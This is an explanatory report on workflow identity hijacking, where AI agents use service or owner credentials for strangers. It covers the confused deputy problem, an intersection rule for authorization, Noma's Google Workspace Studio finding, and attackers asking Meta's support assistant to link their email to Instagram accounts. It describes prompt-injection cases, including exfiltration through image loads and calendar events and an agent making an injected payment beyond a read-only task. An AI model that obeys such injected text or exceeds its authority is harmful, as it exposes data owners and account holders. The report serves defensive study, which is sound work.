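# Workflow identity hijacking: how strangers' inputs make AI agents act with a service's credentials

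## Triggers, service credentials and the confused deputy

Workflow identity hijacking means getting an automated AI workflow to use its credentials for someone who lacks the access they give. Companies build such workflows to answer support mail, sort bug reports or process forms, and many run without anyone at the company starting them. Each run starts with an event called a trigger, such as an incoming email, a submitted form or a new issue on a public software project. Often anyone can cause that event. The workflow then acts under an account that belongs to the service or to the person who built the workflow.

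Suppose a small supplier has connected a language model to its billing mailbox. One run goes like this:

1. A message arrives. It asks for the July invoice of a customer called Alder, and its header carries a sender's address.
2. The model reads the message and extracts the request in a form that software can use: fetch invoice, customer Alder, month July.
3. The workflow calls the billing database, using a credential that the builder stored months ago.
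4. A reply goes out with the invoice attached.

The sender's identity is lost between steps two and three. The address in the mail header was only a claim, since anyone can write a false one, but the extracted request doesn't include even that. It has an action and its details, and no field for the person asking. The database receives a valid credential, matches it to the billing workflow and returns the invoice. The database call would have been exactly the same whether the email came from Alder's accountant or Alder's competitor. The workflow uses the address again in step four, but only as a destination.

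### Accounts, keys and tokens

Authentication establishes who is calling, while authorization decides whether a given party may have a particular action performed on a particular resource. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. In the supplier's run, the database correctly authenticated the workflow, but nobody had authorized the sender.

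Workflows usually authenticate with a service account, an API key or an OAuth token. A service account is an account for a program instead of a person. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with its calls. Anyone who has the string can use it, because the receiving service cannot tell the intended program from a thief. OAuth is a standard for letting one application act on a user's account at another. Its tokens carry scopes, which define the actions and resources they permit. Scopes are an improvement, but they are coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "email.send" lets a program send mail but doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task.

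The traditional advice is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of least privilege for each task to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, and notes that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. Agents appeal to builders because they handle requests nobody foresaw, which tempts builders to move further from the ideal and grant a broad credential at the start.

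The result is ambient authority, meaning that a program's authority applies to every call it makes, whatever prompted the call. The supplier's workflow can request Alder's invoice without having to justify the request.

A list of permitted tools does not change this. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a tool's availability, which determines what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which determines what it may do. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) looked for authorization in the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a builder restrict which tools or actions the model can use, but by default none of them checks the values in a particular call against a policy and refuses the call if the policy does not allow it. When he fed LangChain a fixed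 model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, the framework carried out the change on a mock backend. He is promoting a control of his own, which is a reason for some caution, but others can check his finding about defaults against the specific versions of the public code he examined.

### Hardy's compiler

The problem is much older than language models. In his 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX and also recorded statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory.

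The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system checked for the licence, found it and allowed the write, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Checking the compiler's own permissions could not prevent this, because the operating system did check them and the compiler passed. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides on a version of the case, describes the access check as whether the compiler can write to the billing file, which it can. The operating system did not check whether the user could write to that file, which would have been the useful check.

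Hardy considers whether the compiler could have checked the file name instead, and finds a problem with each possible rule. Refusing every file in another directory would block useful work. Refusing files in SYSX would block people with legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when the staff granted the licence.

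Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters". It ran with authority from both the user who invoked it and its licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for his output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give. Hardy was not a neutral judge of this remedy, since he was then senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was based on capabilities, but his diagnosis holds up without it.

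*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the confused deputy failure as a case in which a user lacks a privilege that a deputy holds, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. The definition doesn't require deception, so a plainly worded request can qualify.

The billing mailbox fits the definition, but its case is worse because a stranger who sends an email has no permissions for the system to fall back on. Tymshare's user had an account, so the operating system could in principle have used his. Surapani and colleagues add that an agent's decision depends on its prompt and varies from run to run, that authority is spread over several people and services, and that the hostile request can arrive inside a document or message instead of as an explicit command.

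### The intersection rule

What the compiler lacked suggests a rule. An action should go ahead only if the requester's rights, the workflow's rights and the scope of the task all permit it. If R is the set of actions the requester may have performed, W the set the workflow's credential permits, and T the set the task calls for, then

allowed = R ∩ W ∩ T.

For the supplier, suppose the builder borrowed a finance department account for the workflow. Then

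- W = {read price list, read Alder's invoices, read other customers' invoices, read salaries, send reply}
- T = {read price list, read Alder's invoices, read other customers' invoices, send reply}

since the task is to answer billing questions and nothing about it requires salaries. The outcome now depends on who is asking.

| Requester | R, the requester's rights | R ∩ W ∩ T |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director | price list, all invoices, salaries, a reply | price list, all invoices, a reply |
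| Alder's accountant, identity proven | price list, Alder's invoices, a reply | price list, Alder's invoices, a reply |
| Anonymous sender | price list, a reply | price list, a reply |

The anonymous sender can then get only the information the supplier would give anyone. Without R in the formula, as in the four-step run, the same sender can get every customer's invoices. If T is missing, a run started by the finance director can reach the salary file even though the job doesn't require it. W usually needs no extra work because the database already refuses calls that the credential doesn't cover, but someone has to write the checks for R and T.

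Large systems already apply parts of the rule. GitHub issues two kinds of token to third-party apps. With a user access token, an app that has write permission for a repository can still only read it when the user has only read permission, which is R ∩ W. With an installation access token, success depends on the app's permissions alone. A user has to authorize an app before it can act for them, so a workflow that must respond to strangers cannot count on having user tokens for them. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, supports W ∩ T. AWS describes an administrator who takes on a role with administrative privileges and attaches a policy for that session only, which limits him to two read actions on one storage bucket. WorkOS's *Delegated access for AI agents* (2026), a vendor's blog post, already uses the name "intersection rule". Its opening example shows why T matters even when the requester is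 trusted. A senior engineer with full infrastructure access asks an agent to "clean up old resources", and the engineer's permissions allow the agent to delete far more than the engineer meant.

Microsoft similarly advises builders that an agent that reads customer records, tickets or email should preserve each user's permissions, unless there is a clear product reason and an explicit control for doing otherwise. The delegated access it recommends begins with a user signing in. That user's identity must be established before it can be passed on, for instance by exchanging one token for another.

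The rule has two difficulties. A public support desk exists to serve strangers, so R for an anonymous sender should not be empty, and the owner has to do the tedious but possible work of deciding what belongs in it. The harder problem is that one run may draw on text from many people, and it is unclear whether everyone whose words influenced an action should count as a requester. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The site is unauthenticated, yet its instruction to bake at 350°F is what the user wanted. Their framework therefore accepts instructions from an unauthenticated source when the resulting action serves the user's task. This avoids blocking the recipe but requires judging what serves the task, and they concede that doing so accurately remains an open problem.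 Standards bodies are also at an early stage. In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST (2026) was still asking the public how organizations identify and authorize AI agents.

### Three ways to get the wrong action

A stranger can reach the supplier's invoices by making an ordinary request, using a prompt injection or impersonating someone else. These methods need different fixes, even though their results may look identical in the database log.

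When a request is ordinary, nobody looks up R. The stranger asks for an invoice, and the workflow, which exists to send invoices, sends one. Noma Labs coined the term "workflow identity hijacking" for this situation. Alger (2026) reports in *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* that nobody tricks or manipulates the model in such cases. A more capable model would not obviously help, since the message contains nothing suspicious. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of the person giving an instruction.

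Siu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries and the agent uses its own access to the personnel database. Their definition of a confused deputy assumes an authenticated user, so it doesn't cover an anonymous emailer. The emailer's request does violate their wider framework. If the builder's standing instruction to answer billing mail counts as the task, the request serves that task and passes three of the framework's four tests. It fails only data isolation, which tests whether information may flow from this source to this recipient.

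In a prompt injection, by contrast, someone places instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them against its operator's intent. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize invoices in an inbox, which the user is entitled to do. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't tell it that the job was read-only, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. Checking the user's rights may not stop this, because the user may well be allowed to make payments. The system lacks a check on T and a record of where the instruction came from.

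The choice of model does matter here. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models against injections written to look like part of the user's task. On average, the twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60 per cent of trials, and the fifteen flagship models in 19 per cent. The test counted attempts in a sandbox rather than actual breaches, and the averages come without confidence intervals, but both rates are too high to trust either group of models with access to a payment system.

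When an identity is forged or borrowed, the authorization check can work correctly and still give the wrong answer, because it looks up the wrong person's rights. A sender might put the accountant's address in the header, and a workflow that accepts the address as proof of identity would apply the accountant's rights. Or an attacker might steal a token from an agent and use it from elsewhere, a threat that *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists separately from the confused deputy and escalation through injected text. The fix is stronger authentication, but that doesn't stop an injection in a message that a properly identified user asked the agent to read.

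Researchers do not agree on what "confused deputy" means. *Delegation Without Trust* uses the term only for agents that injected content has manipulated, while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* applies it to any agent that acts on an unauthorized request. The wider sense is closer to Hardy's, since the user in his example typed a file name and injected no instructions.

However the wrong action comes about, W sets the limit on the damage. The supplier's builder borrowed a finance account, so someone could reach the salary file with a hidden instruction, with a blunt request if the agent can choose its own queries, or by posing as the finance director wherever T isn't enforced. If the credential had covered only prices and invoices, none of these methods could have obtained a salary through it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* makes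 the general point that nobody can misuse a credential the system never issued, however clever the agent or the attacker.

Narrow permissions do not restrict who can make requests, though. A workflow that can read only invoices can still send all of them to a competitor. Assessing permissions one at a time also understates the exposure. Reading a sensitive file and sending an email may each be harmless alone, but together they can leak the file, and the supplier's workflow has to do both to answer its mail.

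## An email workflow that answered anyone with its owner's access

Sasi Levi, security research lead at Noma Labs, named workflow identity hijacking in a post on the Noma Labs blog on 9 September 2026. Noma Labs is the research team of Noma Security, which sells software for protecting AI agents. IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?* illustrates the attack with an AI workflow that answers mail sent to a public support address. An outsider emails the address asking for sensitive information from the finance director's latest email, and the workflow replies with it.

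### What Noma reported to Google

Levi wrote that Noma had found a risk of this kind in "Google Workflows" and reported it. According to Noma, Google acknowledged the report and confirmed a fix. IT Brew's article quotes nobody from Google and doesn't describe the workflow Noma tested or Google's fix. Neither IT Brew nor Alger names an organization that lost data this way.

Even the product is uncertain. It could be Google Cloud's Workflows, which developers use to chain cloud services together, or Google's Workspace Studio, where office staff can build automations called flows on top of Gmail, Drive and other Google programs without writing code. Workspace Studio is more likely, because it can start a flow when an email arrives and pass the message to Google's Gemini model. One of the permissions Google lists for its email trigger is also called "workspace.workflows.trigger", which suggests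 Workspace Studio but doesn't prove it.

The release dates make it less certain that Noma tested Studio. When Studio launched, a flow could draft an email but not send one, according to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026). On 17 August, Google announced steps that act on their own, and the first customers began to receive them on 20 August. Google (2026) scheduled the ready-made step for replying within an email thread for release to users on 14 September, five days after Noma's post. If Noma tested Studio, it presumably used another sending step, an early version or a different way of getting the answer out.

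That August, Google changed how Studio handles credentials. In *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, Google product manager Quinney (2026) explains that each flow now gets its own OAuth identity, with only those of the owner's permissions that its steps require, instead of running with the owner's full credentials. This may be the fix Noma had in mind, but Quinney doesn't mention Noma and presents the change as a way to limit the damage from prompt injection. At first the change covered only new flows, with support for existing ones to follow.

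According to SC Media, Noma reported an earlier flaw, called GeminiJack, to Google in June 2025 and worked with the company to resolve it by November, but Google did not disclose the technical details of that fix either.

### The finance director's email, step by step

Google's documentation describes Workspace Studio in enough detail to trace the example through it, though Noma's own workflow may have looked different. Suppose the finance director built the flow to help with customers' questions. Mail to the support address also reaches her inbox, and she has let the AI steps search her Workspace content for answers.

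| What happens | Identity in use | Permission consulted | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider's email arrives and starts the flow | The director's, through her flow | Hers to read Gmail | "Start run", with the director as actor |
| An AI step extracts the request: finance director, latest email | The director's | Hers for Drive, Docs, Sheets and search | "Start step" and "End step", with the director as actor |
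| A second AI step searches her content and finds the email | The director's | The same as in the previous step | "Start step" and "End step", with the director as actor |
| The flow replies with the content | The director's, though Google may display the flow's name | Hers to read and compose Gmail, plus her approval if the administrator requires it | "End run success", her approval if she gave one, and a Gmail entry with the flow's ID and owner |

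Every identity and every permission in the table belongs to the director. Google's *Workspace Studio log events* defines the actor as the user who performed an action or whose flow performed it. The log also has fields for the flow, the run and the step, but Google lists none for an outside sender. The newer entries distinguish the flow from its owner, which helps an administrator tell whether the director sent the email by hand, but they don't connect the disclosure to the person who asked for it.

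An administrator who suspects a flow has to work backwards. The procedure in Google's *Stop a Workspace Studio flow as an admin* is to search for the owner's address and look for a step that finished at about the time of the problem. The administrator could then check which messages reached the inbox just before the run. That may work when few messages arrive, but someone has to suspect a problem first, and the run ended in "success". Jeremy London of Keeper Security, one of the people Alger quotes, wants logs to record who initiated a request, which identity executed it, what data it reached and why the authorization succeeded. Of these, Studio's fields cover only the executing identity and, in part, the data reached.

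The intersection rule needs the requester's rights R, the workflow's rights W and the task's scope T. Here

- R = {read public support information, receive a reply}
- W = {read public support information, read the director's mail, read her files, send a reply}

and T depends on what the director wanted the flow to do. If she meant it to answer customers from product documentation, her mail is outside T, and enforcing either R or T would have protected it. If she designed it to look for answers in her mailbox, her mail is inside T and only R excludes it. R ∩ W ∩ T is the same in both cases, namely public information and a reply.

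The second design may be more common. Rankiteo's *AI Workflow Identity Hijacking Lets Attackers Steal Sensitive Data Without Prompt Injection*, an automated summary of press coverage, describes a workflow that routinely queries an internal system, such as the finance director's mailbox. It adds that automations with a fixed sequence of steps can be as dangerous as agents that choose their own tools. A fixed sequence keeps the agent within T, but this doesn't protect the data when T includes fetching it.

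Google's new flow identities don't change the result much. In Quinney's example, a flow that sends email has no access to Drive, so an attacker who compromises it can reach only the owner's Gmail. But the finance director's latest email is in her Gmail, and the "gmail.readonly" permission that lets the flow read an incoming support request also covers the rest of the mailbox. Drive may be within reach too, because Google lists permissions for Drive, Docs and Sheets for every AI step, whatever the step is for.

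The approval in the last row would do more. According to Google's *Require approval for flows*, an administrator can require the owner to approve any step that shares data outside the organization. By default, the owner must currently approve each such step by hand, although Google plans to let owners choose automatic approval. The reply to the outsider would therefore wait until the director had looked at it, and she knows that a stranger is not allowed to have her mail. In effect, she would be looking up R herself. This works for a flow that sends a few replies a day, but an owner with hundreds to approve will be tempted to stop reading them. An administrator can also switch the requirement off.

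### Why text filters have nothing to find

Levi distinguishes his finding from prompt injection, which manipulates how the model follows instructions. He writes that workflow identity hijacking exploits "whose authority the workflow uses when executing a valid request".

The difference matters for defence because many AI security products inspect text. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, another of Alger's commentators, points out that a chief financial officer and an anonymous attacker can type an identical sentence. A filter that checks only the text must either allow both requests or block both. To tell them apart, it would also need the sender's verified identity and a list of what that person may see, and it would then be doing an authorization check.

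Studio has filters of this kind. Quinney describes classifiers that look for malicious instructions, and a "self-reflection" check that monitors the prompt, context and output and halts the flow when its execution drifts from its purpose. If the finance director built her flow to search her mail, there is no drift to detect, because the request for information fit that purpose.

GeminiJack is the kind of attack such filters can catch. Levi called it a classic indirect prompt injection, meaning that the attacker's instructions reached the model inside material it retrieved. The stolen data left when a browser tried to load an image from the attacker's domain. At the time, Levi advised inspecting every data source that feeds the agent's context. That was reasonable for GeminiJack, which contained a hostile instruction that someone could in principle have found. The same inspection of the outsider's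 support request would find a polite question and no hostile instruction.

Some attacks are harder to classify. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Miggo reported that planted instructions had made Gemini write summaries of private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could see in some company configurations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the instructions escaped detection because they looked plausible in isolation and became dangerous only when Gemini carried them out with its own permissions. This was still prompt injection, since the instructions came from the attacker, not the calendar's owner. But the filters failed for much the same reason as they would in Levi's case, because the harm depended on the permissions behind the action and was hard to detect from the wording.

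### When a sender-domain check works

Levi recommends that organizations verify the domain a request comes from before acting on it. He told IT Brew that he has the workflow's first task check who sent the email and drop it if the sender is outside the organization. He also warns that organizations should never use model guardrails, the instructions and filters meant to keep a model within bounds, as the authorization layer.

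These two pieces of advice conflict if the first task is a prompt to a model. The model would probably drop most outside mail, but it would read the outsider's text while deciding, and that text could influence the decision. If it decided wrongly, the next step would run. The advice is consistent if ordinary code compares the domains and ends the run when they don't match. Studio's "Check if" step is suitable, and Google classes it as internal logic and lists it separately from the AI steps.

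The code also needs something reliable to compare. Mail systems use three standards to test the address in an email's "From" line. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs the message, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a key that the signing domain publishes. Neither standard alone protects the "From" address that a reader sees, because SPF tests a separate return address used during delivery and DKIM verifies only the domain that signed the message, which may be a different one. DMARC requires a domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the domain in the "From" line, and it lets that domain's owner ask other servers to reject mail that fails.

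A sound check therefore reads the DMARC result that the company's own mail server recorded, requires a pass, and compares the sender's whole domain with the company's. Searching the address for the company's name isn't enough, because a lookalike domain can contain it too. Delivery doesn't prove that a message passed, because many domain owners ask only for reports about failing mail, and receiving servers then deliver it like any other.

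The table shows who could get the flow to release the director's latest email under each kind of check.

| Sender | No check | Domain in the "From" line | Domain with a DMARC pass | Lookup of the sender's rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider using his own address | Released | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Outsider forging a company address | Released | Released | Refused | Refused |
| Employee with no right to the director's mail | Released | Released | Released | Refused |
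| The director | Released | Released | Released | Released |

The lookup has to start from the authenticated address too, or it won't block the forger. The forger may gain less than the table suggests, since a reply normally goes to the real owner of the forged address. Forgery is more dangerous when a workflow changes something, such as a supplier's bank details, or sends its answer to another address given in the message.

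The third row is the main weakness of the domain check. In terms of the intersection rule, an authenticated domain check permits

- W ∩ T, if the sender's domain is the company's
- nothing, if it is any other domain

and so it treats every employee as if he had all the workflow's rights. An intern can read the finance director's mail by asking for it. So can anyone who has broken into the intern's mailbox. NHIMG, a site about the identities of software and machines, makes the related point that email-based checks usually prove only that someone has access to an inbox, which is weak grounds for letting an AI workflow create accounts or change permissions.

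Levi's domain check also blocks legitimate email. A customer asking about opening hours is outside the organization, but a support desk needs to answer him. The check suits workflows that only employees should use. It doesn't suit the public address in the example, unless the company answers outsiders through a separate workflow with no access to internal mail.

Even an internal workflow can receive a stranger's words through a colleague. If an employee forwards a customer's message, the sender's domain is correct even though the customer wrote the request. Levi told CTech, an Israeli technology news site, that an attacker sometimes needs only "influence over something your trusted agent will consume". Web forms and shared documents may not come with a sender's domain.

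His other recommendation, which goes further, is an explicit authorization check between the model's output and any sensitive action. In the example, code would run this check before the mailbox search. It would take the sender's authenticated address from the mail server and the mailbox name from the model's output, then look up whether that sender may read that mailbox. Wrong or manipulated output couldn't add to the sender's rights, because the sender's identity wouldn't come from the model. The difficulty is keeping that identity available until the check runs. One way is to pass along a short-lived token that names the requester.

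### Whose credentials a low-code tool uses

Workspace Studio, which lets people build automations without programming, runs each step with the owner's account. The owner signs in when she first adds a step for a service such as Gmail or Drive, and the flow can then run in the background while she is away. According to Google's guide to managing flows' data access, new flows have, by default, the same access to data as the user who created them, and can read, modify and share it on her behalf.

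That can be true even if, as Google claims, flows run with the fewest privileges they need. OAuth permissions limit which services a flow can use and what it can do there, while the owner's access determines which emails and files it can reach. That access may be narrow for a junior employee, but a finance director's flow inherits some of the widest access to confidential data in the company.

Administrators can reduce that access by blocking flows from Workspace data by default, although Google warns that this will stop most flows from running. They can also prevent AI steps from searching Workspace content, which would have stopped the search in the worked example. However, that setting also prevents the steps from automatically including data from the event that started the flow. Both measures shrink W for everyone who uses the flow, without distinguishing the director from the outsider.

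Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a similar product for building agents, lets the builder choose whether a tool the agent calls uses the credentials of the person talking to the agent or credentials the builder has stored. The first option is much safer for an agent that employees chat with, because the connected service applies the employee's own permissions and blocks anything that employee isn't allowed to access. This effectively enforces R without the builder having to write a new check. But it requires the user to be signed in, so an agent that answers public email has to use stored credentials.

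In an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, researchers describe attacking a Copilot Studio agent that listened to an email inbox. They first got it to email them the names of its knowledge sources, the files it draws on for answers. They then obtained the entire contents of one, a file of customer support account owners. The researchers used prompt injection, so this wasn't workflow identity hijacking in Levi's narrow sense, but they too got in through an inbox that accepted mail from anyone. They advise listing the exact addresses that may trigger the agent. Such a list is stricter than a domain check and would keep out the intern, if the mail system authenticates the addresses.

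The choice between an owner's and a user's access existed before AI agents. Looker Studio, Google's tool for building reports from company data, has a setting called owner credentials, which lets people who open a report reach its data using the credential owner's authorization. VPN Central's *Google patched nine “LeakyLooker” flaws in Looker Studio that exposed cross-tenant data* notes that administrators can control whether staff use the setting, because it can expose more data than organizations expect. In one of the flaws, which the security company Tenable found, someone who copied a report became the copy's owner and could gain access to features for querying the connected database without knowing the original owner's password. Google fixed the flaws and said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

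### A new attack or a new name

IT Brew calls workflow identity hijacking a new attack vector. Alger's headline term for it, "backdoor", is misleading because a backdoor is normally a hidden way in, and here the outsider used an address the company had advertised.

Several of Alger's commentators say the problem isn't new. Bradley Smith, also of BeyondTrust, identifies it as the confused deputy problem of 1988, except that the deputy is no longer human, though Hardy's original deputy was a compiler. Chris Radkowski of Pathlock says that specialists in business software have known for years that the danger is in who is allowed to make a request. Haber compares AI workflows on shared accounts to a problem that companies solved for human users long ago. In *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, the security writer senyuuri describes the same pattern in cloud computing, where automated functions,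 pipelines and software builds have a recurring bug in which the automation's check on whom it is acting for is too weak for the privileges it has.

The argument that this is a new problem is based on what language models have changed. A web form in front of a database used to accept a few fixed queries, and a programmer had to decide on each one. A language model turns whatever a stranger writes into a query, so a builder can expose a mailbox without deciding which questions outsiders may ask about it. Rankiteo's summary adds that companies may miss the danger because security teams see the model behaving as intended and conclude that the process is safe. Both points are plausible and explain why the mistake may now be more frequent and harder to notice, but the mistake itself is the same. The older view describes the mechanism better, and the new name is useful mainly because many readers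 take "confused deputy" to mean that someone has confused the model.

Much of the discussion comes from companies with a commercial interest in the problem. Noma Security's *Noma Labs Discovers Critical Vulnerability in Widely Adopted Open Source AI Agent* (2026) advertises a platform that includes identity and access control for agents, so Noma gains when customers worry about workflow identities. Everyone Alger quotes works for a security vendor, and their remedies tend to resemble their products. SailPoint, which sells identity governance, recommends discovering and governing machine identities. Ram Varadarajan, whose company Acalvio sells decoys, says the fix is to plant them, for example as fake executive email threads that no legitimate workflow has a reason to open. Decoys might catch an outsider who asks for one thing after another, but they would do little in the finance director's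 case, where the first request was for her latest email and the flow went straight to the real one.

None of this makes the central claim wrong, since anyone can check it against Google's own list of log fields and permissions. But readers should be cautious about how common or urgent the vendors say the problem is, because neither Alger nor IT Brew gives a count of exposed workflows. Smith first recommends that companies list their AI automations, find the least trusted person who can get content into each one, and assess the workflow as if that person were hostile. He expects this audit to take a week and the engineering fixes that Noma recommends to take quarters.

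## Meta's support assistant and the Instagram account takeovers

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts using Meta's AI support assistant. They asked it to link their own email address to someone else's account, received a code at that address and used the code to set a new password. They could then log in as the account's owner and do anything the owner could, whereas the outsider who wrote to the finance director's flow got only a single email.

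### An assistant for people who cannot log in

Meta built the assistant to deal with slow account recovery. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, as saying that an owner could spend weeks going back and forth with an automated ticketing system to recover a locked Instagram account. In December 2025, Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced a test of an AI support assistant on Facebook, along with recovery procedures that made more use of familiar devices and locations.

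Meta launched its support assistant more widely on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) promised that it would resolve problems "from start to finish", including by resetting passwords and updating profile settings, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta's product page also lists changing contact information and helping people regain access. Meta had begun to offer the assistant to people who couldn't log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada.

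Account recovery is a privileged action, even though anyone can request it. A login checks a secret that the owner set up earlier, while recovery replaces that secret, so whoever controls recovery controls the account without learning the old password. The person requesting recovery has also almost always failed to log in the normal way.

The usual password reset gets round this neatly. Anyone may request a reset link for any account, because the link goes to the address on file, where normally only the owner can read it. The service doesn't need to know who asked. In terms of the intersection rule, a person who has proved nothing about himself has

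- R = {reset link to the address on file}

but Meta's recovery system could in practice do more:

- W = {reset link to the address on file, reset link to any other address}

T doesn't rule out a stranger's address, because the task is to get owners back into their accounts and some owners need to use a new address after losing access to their old mailbox. Only R rules it out.

### What each check established

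Krebs describes a video that pro-Iranian hackers released on Telegram. In it, the attacker appears to connect from near the target's home town, begins a password reset and chooses to chat with the assistant. He asks it to link the account to a new email address, and it sends a one-time code to that address. The news site TechCrunch verified that the mailbox shown in the video had received the code, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*.

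So the system did check some things, but most of them had little to do with who owned the account.

| Check | What passing it establishes | Result for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the connection | The request seems to come from the owner's area | Passed, using a VPN, a service that can disguise a location |
| Code sent to the new address | The requester can read that mailbox | Passed, since the mailbox was his |
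| Selfie video, in some cases | The face looks like the owner's | Reportedly passed with AI-generated video |
| Comparison with the address on file | The link will go to the owner's known mailbox | The system did not properly perform it |
| Two-factor authentication at login | The person has the owner's phone or authenticator app | Failed |

The code may have made the exchange look secure, because services often use codes to confirm who someone is. In this case the code went to the attacker's own address, so it confirmed only that he could receive messages there.

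The role of location in the takeovers is partly an inference. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) connects the attackers' use of a VPN with Meta's December statement that its systems had become better at recognizing familiar locations. Meta's launch post had described its AI preventing a takeover after detecting a new location, a password change and profile edits. An attacker who seemed to be in the owner's area would have avoided the first of those signs.

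The evidence for faked selfies is weaker. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts* relays a claim by The CyberSec Guru that attackers fooled Meta's automated identity check with video clips made from victims' public photos. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) also reports that attackers used AI to get past selfie checks in some cases. But neither Krebs's description of the video nor Meta's account of the flaw mentions a selfie. Some attackers may have faked video, but the basic method didn't require it.

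### Accounts, numbers and conflicting dates

The takeovers became public at the end of May, when the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, began posting pro-Iranian material. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report on the method, also named the accounts of the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed that the Obama account had been hacked but disputed that the hackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). Other attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. Krebs reports that hackers claimed the usernames they took were worth more than half a million dollars.

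The best figure for the total is 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, from Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Meta calls the number an upper bound in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there. It counts users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorized person had probably entered, but some of those people may have been owners recovering their own accounts. Some reports mistakenly gave the total as "at least" 20,225, including *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, which broke the news of the Maine filing.

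Internal Meta documents put the number of affected accounts higher, at about 34,000, Isaac and Tan report in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026). According to the documents, attackers breached 20,000 of these accounts and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The remaining 14,000 or so may be accounts where an attacker got a reset but couldn't log in, though this explanation appears in neither the article nor Meta's letter.

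Maine's listing dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, a little over six weeks later. Hackers may have known the method for longer. Engadget, citing 404 Media, says that Telegram users had discussed it since March, and The CyberSec Guru dates the first mention to late March, within two weeks of the launch. Isaac and Tan's article says hackers found the bug in May, but its photo caption says March. Krebs reports that word spread on several Telegram channels on 31 May. These accounts are consistent if a few people used the method quietly for weeks before it became widely known, and if 17 April is the date of the earliest misuse Meta could identify.

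Sources disagree on the date of the fix. The Decoder reports that Meta shipped an emergency fix on the evening of Friday 29 May, while MacRumors says only that the patch came over the weekend. In its letter, Meta says it discovered the flaw on Sunday 31 May and disabled the tool the same day. The letter is the better source because it is a formal statement to a state official, and a Friday fix would have come two days before Meta says it discovered the flaw. Still, a company has reason to report a short gap between discovery and repair, and nobody outside Meta has confirmed either date.

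Meta spokesman Andy Stone said on Monday 1 June that the company had resolved the issue. The next day, according to The Next Web, more users reported losing their accounts and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Android Authority reported one channel's claim that Meta had only removed a support button. Stone replied that Meta had already secured the affected accounts and that some people might receive reset notices. Some of the users' reports could have come from people who received these notices or were late to discover earlier thefts. Others could stem from a second method, through Facebook's recovery process, which The CyberSec Guru described as still unpatched.

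### The model or the code behind it

Meta says in its letter that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blames a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to verify that the address given by the person requesting a reset matched the one on the account. The system should have rejected an unknown address, but sent it a link instead. Stone told Isaac and Tan that some internal back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

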